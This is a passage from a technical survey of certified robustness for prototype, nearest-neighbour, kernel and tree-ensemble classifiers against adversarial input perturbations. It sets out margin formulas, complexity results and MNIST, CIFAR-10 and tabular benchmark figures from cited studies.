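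The last factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and it equals 1 only if the input lies on the segment between the prototypes. An image usually differs from both prototypes in many ways that do not affect which is closer. Its distances to the prototypes are then large compared with the distance between the prototypes, so the hypothesis margin is far smaller than the exact radius. For a Euclidean classifier with 4,000 prototypes that Voráček and Hein trained on MNIST, the mean hypothesis margin is 0.39 and the mean exact radius is 1.99.

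The formula also avoids the usual loss from converting a certified radius from one norm to another. Dividing the mean ℓ2 radius by √784 = 28 would give a mean guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of only 0.07, while Voráček and Hein's direct ℓ∞ bounds for the same classifier average 0.16.

### Many prototypes

Suppose the predicted class, A, has a second prototype at (3, 2). The input (1, 1) is still closest to (0, 0). To reach the rival class B, it must now be at least as close to (4, 0) as to each of A's prototypes. The input is 1.0 from the boundary between (4, 0) and (0, 0) and about 1.12 from the boundary between (4, 0) and (3, 2), so an attacker must move it at least 1.12. Moving it only that far fails, because the nearest point on the second boundary, (1.5, 0), is still closer to (0, 0) than to (4, 0). The nearest point that meets both conditions is (2, 0.25), where the two boundaries cross, at a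 distance of exactly 1.25.

Quadratic programming can find the smallest perturbation δ that changes the prediction. For each rival prototype, one program minimises ‖δ‖² subject to one linear condition per prototype of the predicted class. The smallest ‖δ‖ across these programs is the exact robustness radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for the one-nearest-neighbour rule. The method takes polynomial time, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and tree ensembles.

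The smallest change that flips a prediction need not point straight at a training example of another class, although earlier researchers had claimed that it always does. In the example above, moving from (1, 1) straight towards (4, 0) takes a change of about 1.58 to flip the prediction, which is more than the smallest change needed. Wang and colleagues show that the error from relying on the earlier claim can be arbitrarily large.

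For an MNIST image, the method involves about 54,000 programs, one for each training image of another class. A commercial solver took 20 seconds on a single program with n = 6,000. At that rate, one test image would take about 12 days. Bounds make nearly all of these programs unnecessary. Once the program for one rival has given a successful change of size 1.25, no rival whose wall is more than 1.25 away can improve on it. For example, the wall between (0, 0) and a second B prototype at (0, 6) is 2.0 away, so the search can skip that prototype. Wang and colleagues cut the average number of programs per image from 25.49 to 2.53 by starting with the nearest rivals.

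The wall distances also give a certificate without solving any optimization program. Each rival contributes the input's distance to the farthest of its walls with the predicted class, and the smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the exact radius. In the example with A's two prototypes and (4, 0), the bound is 1.12. On 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the bound averaged 1.370 for the one-nearest-neighbour rule, and the exact radius averaged 1.491.

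Voráček and Hein made these bounds fast enough to use in training. One shortcut considers only the boundaries between the nearest prototype of the predicted class and the prototypes of other classes. It takes about as much computation as the hypothesis margin and never gives a smaller radius. They also exclude changes that would put a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1, which raises the average ℓ2 bound on their MNIST classifier from 1.86 to 1.96, close to the exact 1.99. Computing the exact radius takes about half a second per image.

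### Which pairs of norms are tractable

The norm that measures the attack can differ from the one the classifier uses to compare distances. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to compute the exact radius for each pair of norms when pixel values must lie between 0 and 1.

| Distance used by the classifier | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
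| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The smallest adversarial perturbation is easy to compute when the classifier uses Euclidean distance, because the boundary between any two prototypes is a hyperplane. The constraints are therefore linear, and the problem becomes a quadratic program for ℓ2 attacks and a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

For ℓ1 distances, the problem can be hard with only two prototypes. Changing one entry of the input affects the comparison only while that entry lies between the corresponding entries of the two prototypes. An attacker may have to move an entry a long way before reaching that range, so each entry offers a fixed gain for a fixed amount of change. Choosing the best entries within a limit on total change is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. An ℓ∞ attacker does not have to choose between entries, because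 the limit applies to each entry separately.

With ℓ∞ distances, finding an attack is easy when there are two prototypes but can be hard when there are many. To get far enough from one prototype, the attacker needs only one entry to take an extreme value, and there may be several entries to choose from. Each prototype of the predicted class adds another either-or condition, and meeting them all at once can encode the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

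Good bounds are possible in practice despite worst-case hardness. For an ℓ∞ classifier on MNIST, Voráček and Hein certify 78.68% of the test images at radius 0.3, and their attack leaves 78.86% correctly classified, so the exact robust accuracy lies between these two figures.

### Learning the prototypes

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is the classic family of methods for training prototypes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trace it to work by Kohonen in 1990. The original method moved the prototypes by a heuristic rule. In 1995, Sato and Yamada replaced the rule with a differentiable loss in generalized LVQ (GLVQ). For each training example, this loss is

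(d₊ − d₋)/(d₊ + d₋),

where d₊ now refers to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d₋ to the nearest of any other class. The loss lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the prediction is correct. Lowering it pulls the correct prototype closer and pushes the rival away, which tends to enlarge the hypothesis margin.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried a loss for a chosen radius ε, max(d₊ − d₋ + 2ε, 0), which is zero when the hypothesis margin is at least ε. On MNIST, the GLVQ loss often gave better certificates at almost every radius, even though it has no target radius.

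They also trained a probabilistic form of LVQ with cross-entropy, which reached 98.3% clean accuracy on MNIST, but a gradient-based attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to zero. Their GLVQ model had 96.3% clean accuracy and kept 83.6% under the same kind of attack. The probabilistic model's failure shows that storing prototypes is not enough to make a classifier robust. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the probabilistic model used Euclidean distances and the GLVQ model used ℓ∞ distances.

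Voráček and Hein train on their improved bound instead of the hypothesis margin. For each training example, they compute a signed radius, negative if the example is misclassified, and cap it at R. Training maximises the average capped radius. Without the cap, a few examples with very large radii could make up for many with small ones. For correctly classified examples, the average capped radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy from radius 0 to R, so the objective closely matches the certified accuracy that training is meant to improve.

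### Results on MNIST

The next table gives Voráček and Hein's ℓ2 results. PNPC is their prototype classifier with 400 prototypes per class. The neural networks include GloRob, which bounds its Lipschitz constant; CAP, which trains with a convex relaxation of the network; and a network built from convolutions that preserve ℓ2 distances. The figures for the prototype and neighbour rules are exact, but those for smoothing hold only with high probability.

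| Model | Clean accuracy | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| One nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| GloRob | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Distance-preserving convolutions | 98.1% | – | 61.0% | – |
| CAP | 88.1% | – | 44.5% | – |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | 0% |
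| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | 44.9% |

Much of the progress came from better certificates for existing models. Saralajew and colleagues used the hypothesis margin to certify 34.4% of the test images for their GLVQ model at radius 1.58, while the exact calculation certifies 67.1% for the same model. The new training objective then added about six percentage points. Learned prototypes also performed much better than the full training set, with 4,000 stored points instead of 60,000.

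PNPC's lead over the neural networks is in certified robust accuracy. An attack on GloRob at radius 1.58 left 81.9% of the images correctly classified, so its true robust accuracy at that radius is between the certified 62.8% and 81.9%, and it may be more robust than PNPC. The distance-preserving network was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for CIFAR-10, and Voráček and Hein acknowledge that their adaptation of it to MNIST was probably not optimal.

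Neural networks do better under ℓ∞ attacks. At radius 0.3, ℓ∞-distance networks reach 93.1% certified accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the ℓ∞ version of PNPC and 80.8% for an ℓ∞ GLVQ model. A two-layer distance network can reproduce an ℓ∞ nearest-neighbour rule on its training points, so the deeper networks evidently gain from learning something other than a list of examples.

Euclidean prototypes do better when the attacker can choose among norms. Voráček and Hein's PNPC, which they did not train for several norms at once, has an exact robust accuracy of 85.8% on MNIST against the union of balls that Croce and Hein used. The robust accuracy of Croce and Hein's network is between 79.2%, the certified lower bound, and 87.6%, the upper bound found by attacks.

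### Voting among several neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k closest training examples, so a single mislabelled example has less influence. With two classes and an odd k, the winner is the class whose m-th nearest example is closer, where m = (k + 1)/2. Each distance changes by no more than the input moves, so the m-th smallest distance does too. Half the difference between the two classes' m-th smallest distances is therefore a certified radius. When k = 1, this radius is the hypothesis margin.

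Finding the exact radius is much harder. For k = 1, each training example has one cell, but for larger k, each possible set of k nearest examples can have its own. With 60,000 examples and k = 3, there are about 3.6 × 10^13 such sets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, found that the running time depends mainly on the number of cells, since searching a single cell is quick.

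Wang and colleagues avoid the enumeration with a bound based on wall distances. Rival examples win the vote only if at least m of them are among the k nearest, which leaves at most m − 1 examples of the original class. Each of those rivals must therefore be closer to the changed input than all but m − 1 examples of the original class. The bound is found by taking the m-th largest wall distance for each rival, then the m-th smallest of these values over all rivals. Computing it takes no longer for large k than for small k.

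The bound becomes less informative as k grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, the average lower bound fell slightly, from 2.268 at k = 1 to 2.183 at k = 9, while the smallest successful changes that their attack found grew from 2.494 to 3.786. Voting over more neighbours might make the classifier considerably more robust, or the attack might become worse at finding small changes.

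Theory suggests that a modest increase in k does not help when labels are noisy. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that, in regions where the same input can have either label, robustness falls to zero for any fixed k as the training set grows. Intuitively, a dense enough training set has a small cluster of minority labels near almost every point. The behaviour changes once k is of order √(dn log n), for n examples in d dimensions. For MNIST, that is about 22,700 of the 60,000 training examples, ignoring constants.

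### Removing training points

Another remedy for noisy labels is to delete troublesome training examples. Adversarial pruning, from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, removes the fewest examples needed to make the rest r-separated, meaning that examples with different labels are more than 2r apart. A one-nearest-neighbour rule then certifies every remaining example at radius r.

To choose which examples to remove, the method links every two differently labelled examples within 2r of each other, then looks for the smallest set of examples that touches every link. Removing one mislabelled example in the middle of another class may delete dozens of links. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set efficiently. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Both methods leave no two differently labelled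 examples within 2r of each other, and a poor choice only discards more data.

The guarantee covers only the remaining examples, not new inputs or the deleted examples. Yang and colleagues justify the method by comparing it with the classifier that would have the highest robust accuracy if the data distribution were known. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that nearest-neighbour rules trained on pruned data approach this accuracy as the training set grows.

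Pruning would delete nothing from the standard image benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, because their training images are already separated at the usual test radii. It suits noisy data with fewer dimensions, where examples of different classes overlap.

### Why pixel distances fail on photographs

On CIFAR-10, a one-nearest-neighbour rule with Euclidean distance has 35.7% clean accuracy. The prototype classifier PNPC reaches 49.2% clean accuracy and 41.9% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. LipNeXt, the large 1-Lipschitz network, has 85.0% clean accuracy without extra training images. At this radius, both models certify about 85% of the images they classify correctly, so PNPC has lower certified accuracy because it misclassifies more unperturbed images.

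The mistakes come from measuring distance pixel by pixel. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, so the shifted copy is at an ℓ2 distance of √d from the original, where d is the number of pixels. A plain grey image is only half as far away, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would match the stripes with the grey image before their shifted copy. In photographs, differences in position, pose, lighting and background can all change the pixels more than a change of object does. MNIST largely avoids the problem because its digits are centred, similar in size and drawn on an empty background.

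One partial solution is to replace each prototype point with a flat surface that covers common variations within a class. The distance to such a surface changes by no more than the input moves, so the hypothesis margin remains valid. With one 100-dimensional surface per class, Saralajew and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59.5%, with 44.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Larger gains require measuring distances between learned features, but the hypothesis margin then certifies robustness to changes in those features rather than in the pixels.

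## Prototype and maximum-margin classifiers on learned features

Researchers usually put a neural network in front of a prototype classifier to avoid comparing photographs pixel by pixel. The network φ turns an image into a short vector of features, perhaps 64 numbers, and a simple classifier, called the head, assigns a class to that vector. The head may be a linear classifier, a support-vector machine or a set of prototypes. All three have closed-form certificates, but these cover only changes to the features.

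A radius in feature space means little by itself. Multiplying every feature and prototype by 10 makes the radius ten times larger without changing any predictions. An unconstrained network may also turn a tiny change to the image into a large change in its features.

### From a feature radius to an input radius

Suppose the head gives the same class to every feature vector within ε of φ(x), and φ has Lipschitz constant L. For any input y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε/L,

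‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ ≤ ε,

so y receives the same class as x. The whole classifier therefore has a certified radius of ε/L at x. Khan and colleagues prove this rule for any pair of distance measures, and concede that it is "somewhat trivial". The two spaces can use different norms, as long as L relates those same two norms. With a prototype head, ε is the hypothesis margin. If that margin is 0.3 and L = 2, the input radius is 0.15.

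*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) applies the same reasoning to build test cases with known answers for verifiers. Each of D convolutional blocks has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most λ < 1, so an input change of size ε moves the features by at most λ^D × ε. The score of a linear head with weights w changes by at most ‖w‖1 × λ^D × ε, and the prediction holds if the original score gap is larger than this bound. Ten blocks with λ = 0.9 shrink any change to at most 35% of its size.

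Shrinking the features does not by itself make a trained classifier robust, because the classes also move closer together. This doesn't happen in the test cases, where the score gap is set by hand. Halving every feature of a trained classifier halves both ε and L, so ε/L stays the same. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same features has L = 0 but can't distinguish the classes.

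The proof uses the bound L only between x and inputs within ε/L of x, so L doesn't have to hold everywhere. If it holds only within a distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and ε/L. For example, with ε = 0.5, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1 rather than 0.25. A bound on the network's gradient throughout the ball of radius r is enough. Checking the gradient only at x would miss cases where the network is flat at x but steep a short distance away. Similarly, a bound that holds around the training images may not hold around a test image.

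### Support-vector machines and kernels

A linear support-vector machine (SVM) uses the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. With labels of 1 and −1, it minimises ‖w‖2 while requiring the label times the score (w·x + b) to be at least 1 for every example. The closest examples are then 1/‖w‖2 from the boundary, so the smallest weight vector gives the widest margin. If the classes overlap, a soft-margin version allows violations but penalises them.

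For a new input, the linear radius formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in any norm, but training widens only the ℓ2 margin. Widening the ℓ∞ margin would require minimising ‖w‖1 instead. With several classes and one linear score for each, the radius is the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors, minimised over all rivals.

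A kernel SVM applies the same method to features it never computes explicitly. A kernel function k(x, x′) returns the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), and the score is the sum of aᵢk(xᵢ, x) over the training examples xᵢ with weights aᵢ, plus a constant. The boundary is flat in feature space but can be curved in the input space. The feature radius is |score|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j.

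Whether this radius transfers to the input depends on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖2²), so every feature vector has length 1 and

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖2²) ≤ 2γ‖x − x′‖2².

The feature map therefore has Lipschitz constant √(2γ), and the certified ℓ2 radius at the input is

|score| / (‖w‖√(2γ)).

A larger γ lets the boundary follow the training data more closely, but it also increases how much the feature map can stretch distances. With γ = 2, the Lipschitz bound converts a feature radius of 0.5 into an input radius of 0.25. Solving the exact expression for the distance raises the input radius only to 0.258.

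The feature map of the quadratic kernel (x·x′)² has no global Lipschitz constant, because its features are products of pairs of input entries. The ratio of the distance between two inputs' features to the distance between the inputs can approach the sum of the inputs' Euclidean norms. MNIST images have norm at most 28 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so L = 56 is valid for those images, but dividing the margin by 56 gives a small certified radius.

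Deep feature maps have no comparably tight formula, so the designer has to control L during training or build the limit into the layers.

### Limiting the stretch by sampling

Khan and colleagues tried to control L during training with a penalty. For each training image x, they add Gaussian noise to get a neighbour y, and add to the loss

max(‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖², 0),

multiplied by a weight λ. This takes one extra pass through the network for each batch, much less than adversarial training. Their main experiments use L = 0.032 and λ = 10.

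They trained small convolutional networks with and without this penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with images here reduced to 64 × 64 pixels). They then froze each network and compared three heads on the same features: the linear layer from the first stage, a linear SVM, and one learned prototype per class, which is an image that the network maps into feature space. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over five held-out parts of the training data.

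| Head | Lipschitz penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| Linear | yes | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| SVM | no | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| SVM | yes | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Prototypes | no | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Prototypes | yes | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |

Two of the attacks follow the gradient of the loss within an ℓ∞ ball. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and projected gradient descent takes 20 or 40. The third, the Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the prediction.

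The penalty helped most on MNIST. Under projected gradient descent at radius 0.20, the prototype head with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while the accuracy of every model without it fell to nearly zero. The average ℓ2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head, and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two heads. Even so, ℓ∞-distance networks have certified accuracy above 92% on MNIST at the larger radius of 0.3.

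On the colour images the benefit was smaller and less consistent. For the prototype head, the average change stayed at 0.194 on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.387 to 0.414 on Imagenette, a difference within one standard deviation. Under projected gradient descent on Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best. For the linear and SVM heads on CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues report in their results section that the penalty clearly helped both against small attacks, but write in their discussion that it helped neither.

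They conclude that the choice of head mattered more than the penalty, and attribute the prototype head's advantage to its hypothesis margin. But with only one prototype per class, comparing Euclidean distances is also a linear rule, so all three heads have flat boundaries and exact radii in feature space. The heads differ in where training places those boundaries. The gradient attacks also used a different loss for the prototype head, which might account for part of its advantage. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the attack's loss, which made the models appear far more robust than they were.

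The penalty only discourages violations at sampled neighbours, so none of these results is a certificate. Khan and colleagues measured how often the sampled pairs still violated the bound at the end of training.

| Dataset | Violations at λ = 10 | Average stretch at λ = 10 | Violations at λ = 100 | Clean accuracy, λ = 10 to λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.028 | 4% | 98.3% to 98.1% |
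| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.081 | 40% | 75.5% to 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 55% | 0.041 | 13% | 66.5% to 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10 even the average stretch is 2.5 times the target of 0.032. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness empirical and state that ε/L is not a certified radius here.

The largest stretch must be higher than the average, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. For a linear map from d inputs to n features, the average stretch in a random direction is at most √(n/d) times the largest. The MNIST network maps 784 pixels to 16 features, so this factor is 1/7. If the network were roughly linear over the range of the noise, an average of 0.028 would imply a largest stretch of at least 0.196, about six times the target.

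A certificate requires a limit that holds for every input. Brau and colleagues note that penalties bring the weights close to the permitted set but don't guarantee that they reach it. They contrast this with layers that convert freely chosen parameters into permitted weights. A prototype head on a network of such layers would have an input certificate equal to its hypothesis margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant L.

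### Prototypes with radial basis functions

A radial basis function turns the distance to a stored point into a similarity that decreases as the distance grows. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) derives certificates for classifiers that combine such similarities. The stored points, called components, do not belong to particular classes. Either the presence or the absence of a component in the input can count as evidence for a class.

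The derivation is simplest when only presence counts. The score of class c is then a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights, of terms exp(−‖x − wₖ‖/σₖ). Moving the input by t changes each distance by at most t, so it changes each term by a factor of at most e^(t/σ), where σ is the smallest of the widths σₖ. The winning score p₁ therefore stays at or above p₁e^(−t/σ), and a rival score p₂ stays at or below p₂e^(t/σ). The prediction cannot change while

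t < (σ/2) × ln(p₁/p₂).

If each class has a single component and all widths are equal, this is the hypothesis margin. If absent components also contribute evidence, the condition becomes quadratic in e^(t/σ) and still has a closed-form solution.

The resulting certificates are weak. On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1, a 20-component model that Saralajew and colleagues trained to enlarge this bound has 87.8% clean accuracy and 62.8% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy is 15.2%. An ordinary prototype classifier with two prototypes per class has 80.5% clean accuracy and 32.3% certified accuracy, based on its hypothesis margin. Replacing each component with a flat surface raises clean accuracy to 91.9% but lowers certified accuracy to 1.6%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the weak certificates to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which loosens the bound each time.

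These bounds apply to pixel changes only if the model compares pixels directly. Saralajew and colleagues put their head on a large pretrained network and reached 87.8% accuracy on photographs of bird species, but their stability analysis then covers changes to the features rather than to the pixels. The deep model uses normalised inner products instead of exponentials of distances, which they could not train reliably on deep features.

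### Certificates under a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein avoid the stretching problem by measuring the attack in feature space. They use LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of image similarity better than pixel distances. LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, an image classifier with fixed weights, and takes the features at several layers. It rescales the feature vector at each position in a layer to length 1. It then averages the squared differences between the two images' vectors over positions, sums over layers and takes the square root.

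The LPIPS distance between images x and y is the Euclidean distance between two long feature vectors, φ(x) and φ(y). The threat model allows any change to the image that moves φ(x) by at most r. Since the input distance is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ by definition, L equals 1 in the composition rule without any constraint on AlexNet, and a feature radius is also an LPIPS radius.

Voráček and Hein place the prototypes in this feature space, where the boundary between two prototypes is flat. The distance to that boundary is already a valid certificate, but the nearest point on it may not correspond to any image. The feature vector at each position has a fixed norm and no negative entries, so image features lie on part of a product of spheres.

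Constraints on the features can greatly increase the distance to the decision boundary. For example, two-dimensional features with length 1 and nonnegative entries lie on a quarter circle. Suppose φ(x) = (1, 0) and the class changes where the first entry drops to 0.8. Without the constraints, the distance to the boundary is 0.2. With them, the only reachable boundary point is (0.8, 0.6), which is about 0.63 away.

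The spheres make the full search for the nearest boundary point nonconvex, so Voráček and Hein solve its dual, a related problem whose value never exceeds the true minimum. The dual has a single unknown, which they find by repeatedly halving an interval. The certificate also covers some feature vectors that satisfy the length and sign conditions but come from no image, so it can be smaller than the true LPIPS distance.

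On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier has 80.3% clean accuracy. At the LPIPS radius used for comparison, its certified accuracy is 40.5%, and its accuracy under an attack designed for LPIPS is 70.3%. An adversarially trained network from Laidlaw and colleagues has 71.6% clean accuracy but only 9.8% accuracy under attack. The prototype classifier's certified accuracy is thus about four times the other network's accuracy under attack.

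That guarantee does not carry over to small pixel changes. AlexNet's features can change a lot when the pixels barely change, and rescaling each feature vector to length 1 can magnify a tiny change in a vector near zero. Voráček and Hein attacked the same classifier in ordinary norms and found the following accuracies.

| Threat model | Radii | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 49%, 23%, 2%, 0% |
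| ℓ2 | 0.14, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 51%, 29%, 5%, 0% |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, their prototype classifier on raw pixels has an exact robust accuracy of 32.7%. The perceptual classifier is far more accurate on unperturbed images, but its robust accuracy at this radius is at most 23%.

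## Decision stumps and tree ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. A decision stump is a tree with a single test. One small tree is rarely accurate, so practitioners usually add up the outputs of many trees and predict the class from the sign of the total. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, the main ensembles of this kind, are popular for tabular data such as medical and financial records.

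A certificate for a tree ensemble has to establish which thresholds an attacker can cross and how much crossing them can lower the ensemble's total output. The margin certificate doesn't apply because a tree's output jumps at each threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Exact certificates for stumps

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to calculate exactly the lowest score that an ℓ∞ attack can produce for an ensemble of stumps. Stumps that test the same feature add up to a piecewise-constant function of that feature alone, and the ensemble's score is the sum of these functions. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each feature by up to ε regardless of the others, so the lowest possible score is the sum of each function's minimum over that range.

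Take an ensemble of three stumps, where a positive total means the first class.

| Stump | Question | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is x₁ at least 0.5? | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| B | Is x₁ at least 0.7? | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| C | Is x₂ at least 0.2? | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The input (0.6, 0.5) has a score of 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.9. With ε = 0.15, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. Together, A and B give −0.1 below 0.5, 1.3 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.7 from 0.7 up. The interval for x₁ includes values in all three ranges, so the minimum of A and B together is −0.1. x₂ stays between 0.35 and 0.65, where C always gives 0.6. The lowest possible score is −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, which is positive, so the prediction is certified.

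Minimising each stump separately gives a lower bound of −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.1, which is too low to certify the prediction. The bound is loose because stump A has its lowest output only when x₁ is below 0.5 and stump B only when x₁ is at least 0.7, so no single input produces both. Interval bound propagation is loose for the same reason.

The class changes only if x₁ falls below 0.5 and x₂ falls below 0.2, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.3. The stump-by-stump bound certifies only 0.1.

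The algorithm finds the exact minimum by sorting the thresholds for each feature and checking every constant piece that the interval touches. This takes time proportional to T log T for T stumps. If the minimum is not positive, the pieces that attain it describe a successful attack.

### Why ensembles of deeper trees are harder

Each leaf of a deeper tree corresponds to a box, the set of inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) verifies a single tree by computing the distance from the input to the box of each leaf with a different label. The smallest distance is the exact radius. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

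In an ensemble of deeper trees, a leaf can depend on several features at once, so the total score no longer splits into a sum of one function per feature. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input has a positive score is NP-complete, even with no limit on the size of the change.

The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause is a three-way "or", such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂". Each clause gets its own tree, and a feature above 0.5 stands for "true". Only one combination of the three variables makes a clause false, and the leaf for that combination outputs minus the number of clauses. All other leaves output 1. With 13 clauses, the total is 13 if all of them hold and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails.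 A method that always found an input with a positive total when one exists would therefore solve 3-SAT.

### Verifying a tree ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest successful change with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable for each threshold test records whether the test is true, and a variable for each leaf records whether the input reaches it. The program has four kinds of constraint:

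- Tests on the same feature must be consistent. For example, if x₁ is below 0.5, it is also below 0.7.
- Exactly one leaf is active in each tree.
- The active leaf must agree with the tests on its path.
- The total must have the opposite sign from the original score.

The solver then minimises the size of the change, measured in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

Kantchelian and colleagues applied it to models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25% and a random forest 0.20%, as good as a neural network and a support-vector machine. But on 100 test images, the two tree ensembles were the least robust of the seven models under all four measures. The distances for the neural network and the support-vector machine came from attacks that may have missed smaller changes, so their true advantage over the tree ensembles could be smaller.

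Chen and colleagues avoid the integer program by turning the problem into a graph. Each leaf that the attacker can reach becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, because intervals on a line have this property and a box is an interval in each coordinate. A set of leaves, one per tree, can therefore be active together exactly when it is a clique, meaning that every two of its leaves are joined by an edge.

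Listing all the cliques would give the exact minimum, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Chen and colleagues instead divide the trees into small groups, find the worst clique in each group and add up the results. Merging the groups and repeating the process tightens the bound, and the certificate is valid at every stage. In the stump example, A's low leaf and B's low-scoring leaf share no point, so no edge joins them. Grouping A with B therefore raises the bound from −0.1 to the exact minimum, 0.5.

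The next table compares the two methods on ordinary gradient-boosted trees, with average ℓ∞ radii and times per input. Features lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues ran the integer program on only 50 inputs for MNIST and HIGGS (a particle-physics dataset) because it was slow.

| Dataset | Exact radius | Time | Clique bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.06 s | 0.042 | 0.02 s |
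| MNIST | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| Webspam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

Letting the integer variables take fractional values also gives a valid bound, but on MNIST that bound averaged only 0.003, and computing it took almost as long as the exact method. The radii depend heavily on training. An earlier robust training method by four of the same researchers raised the average exact radius on MNIST from 0.011 to 0.264, and the clique bound was then 0.253.

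The fastest bound to compute treats every tree as its own group. It is the sum of each tree's lowest output among the leaves within reach. Computing it takes time proportional to the total number of leaves, so it is fast enough to use throughout training. The bound is loose when different trees reach their minima at incompatible values of a feature, as A and B do.

Keeping any two thresholds that different trees place on the same feature more than 2ε apart rules out such conflicts. An interval of half-width ε around a feature's value then contains thresholds from at most one tree, so moving the feature within that interval affects no other tree. The attacker can therefore reach all the minima at once, and their sum is exact. Calzavara and colleagues introduced ensembles with this kind of restriction in 2023 and called them large-spread ensembles. The restriction limits how many trees can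 split a feature over a given range, and the limit becomes more severe as ε grows. Some malware detectors instead require every tree to be monotone.

Recent work also analyzes whole models rather than single inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) considers global robustness, which requires that no allowed change to any possible input alters the prediction. A useful classifier whose decisions depend on a continuous feature cannot strictly meet this requirement, because some inputs always lie just beside the decision boundary. The study therefore uses a weaker version based on the model's confidence. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) measures an ensemble's sensitivity with a symbolic and compositional approach.

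### Robust boosting

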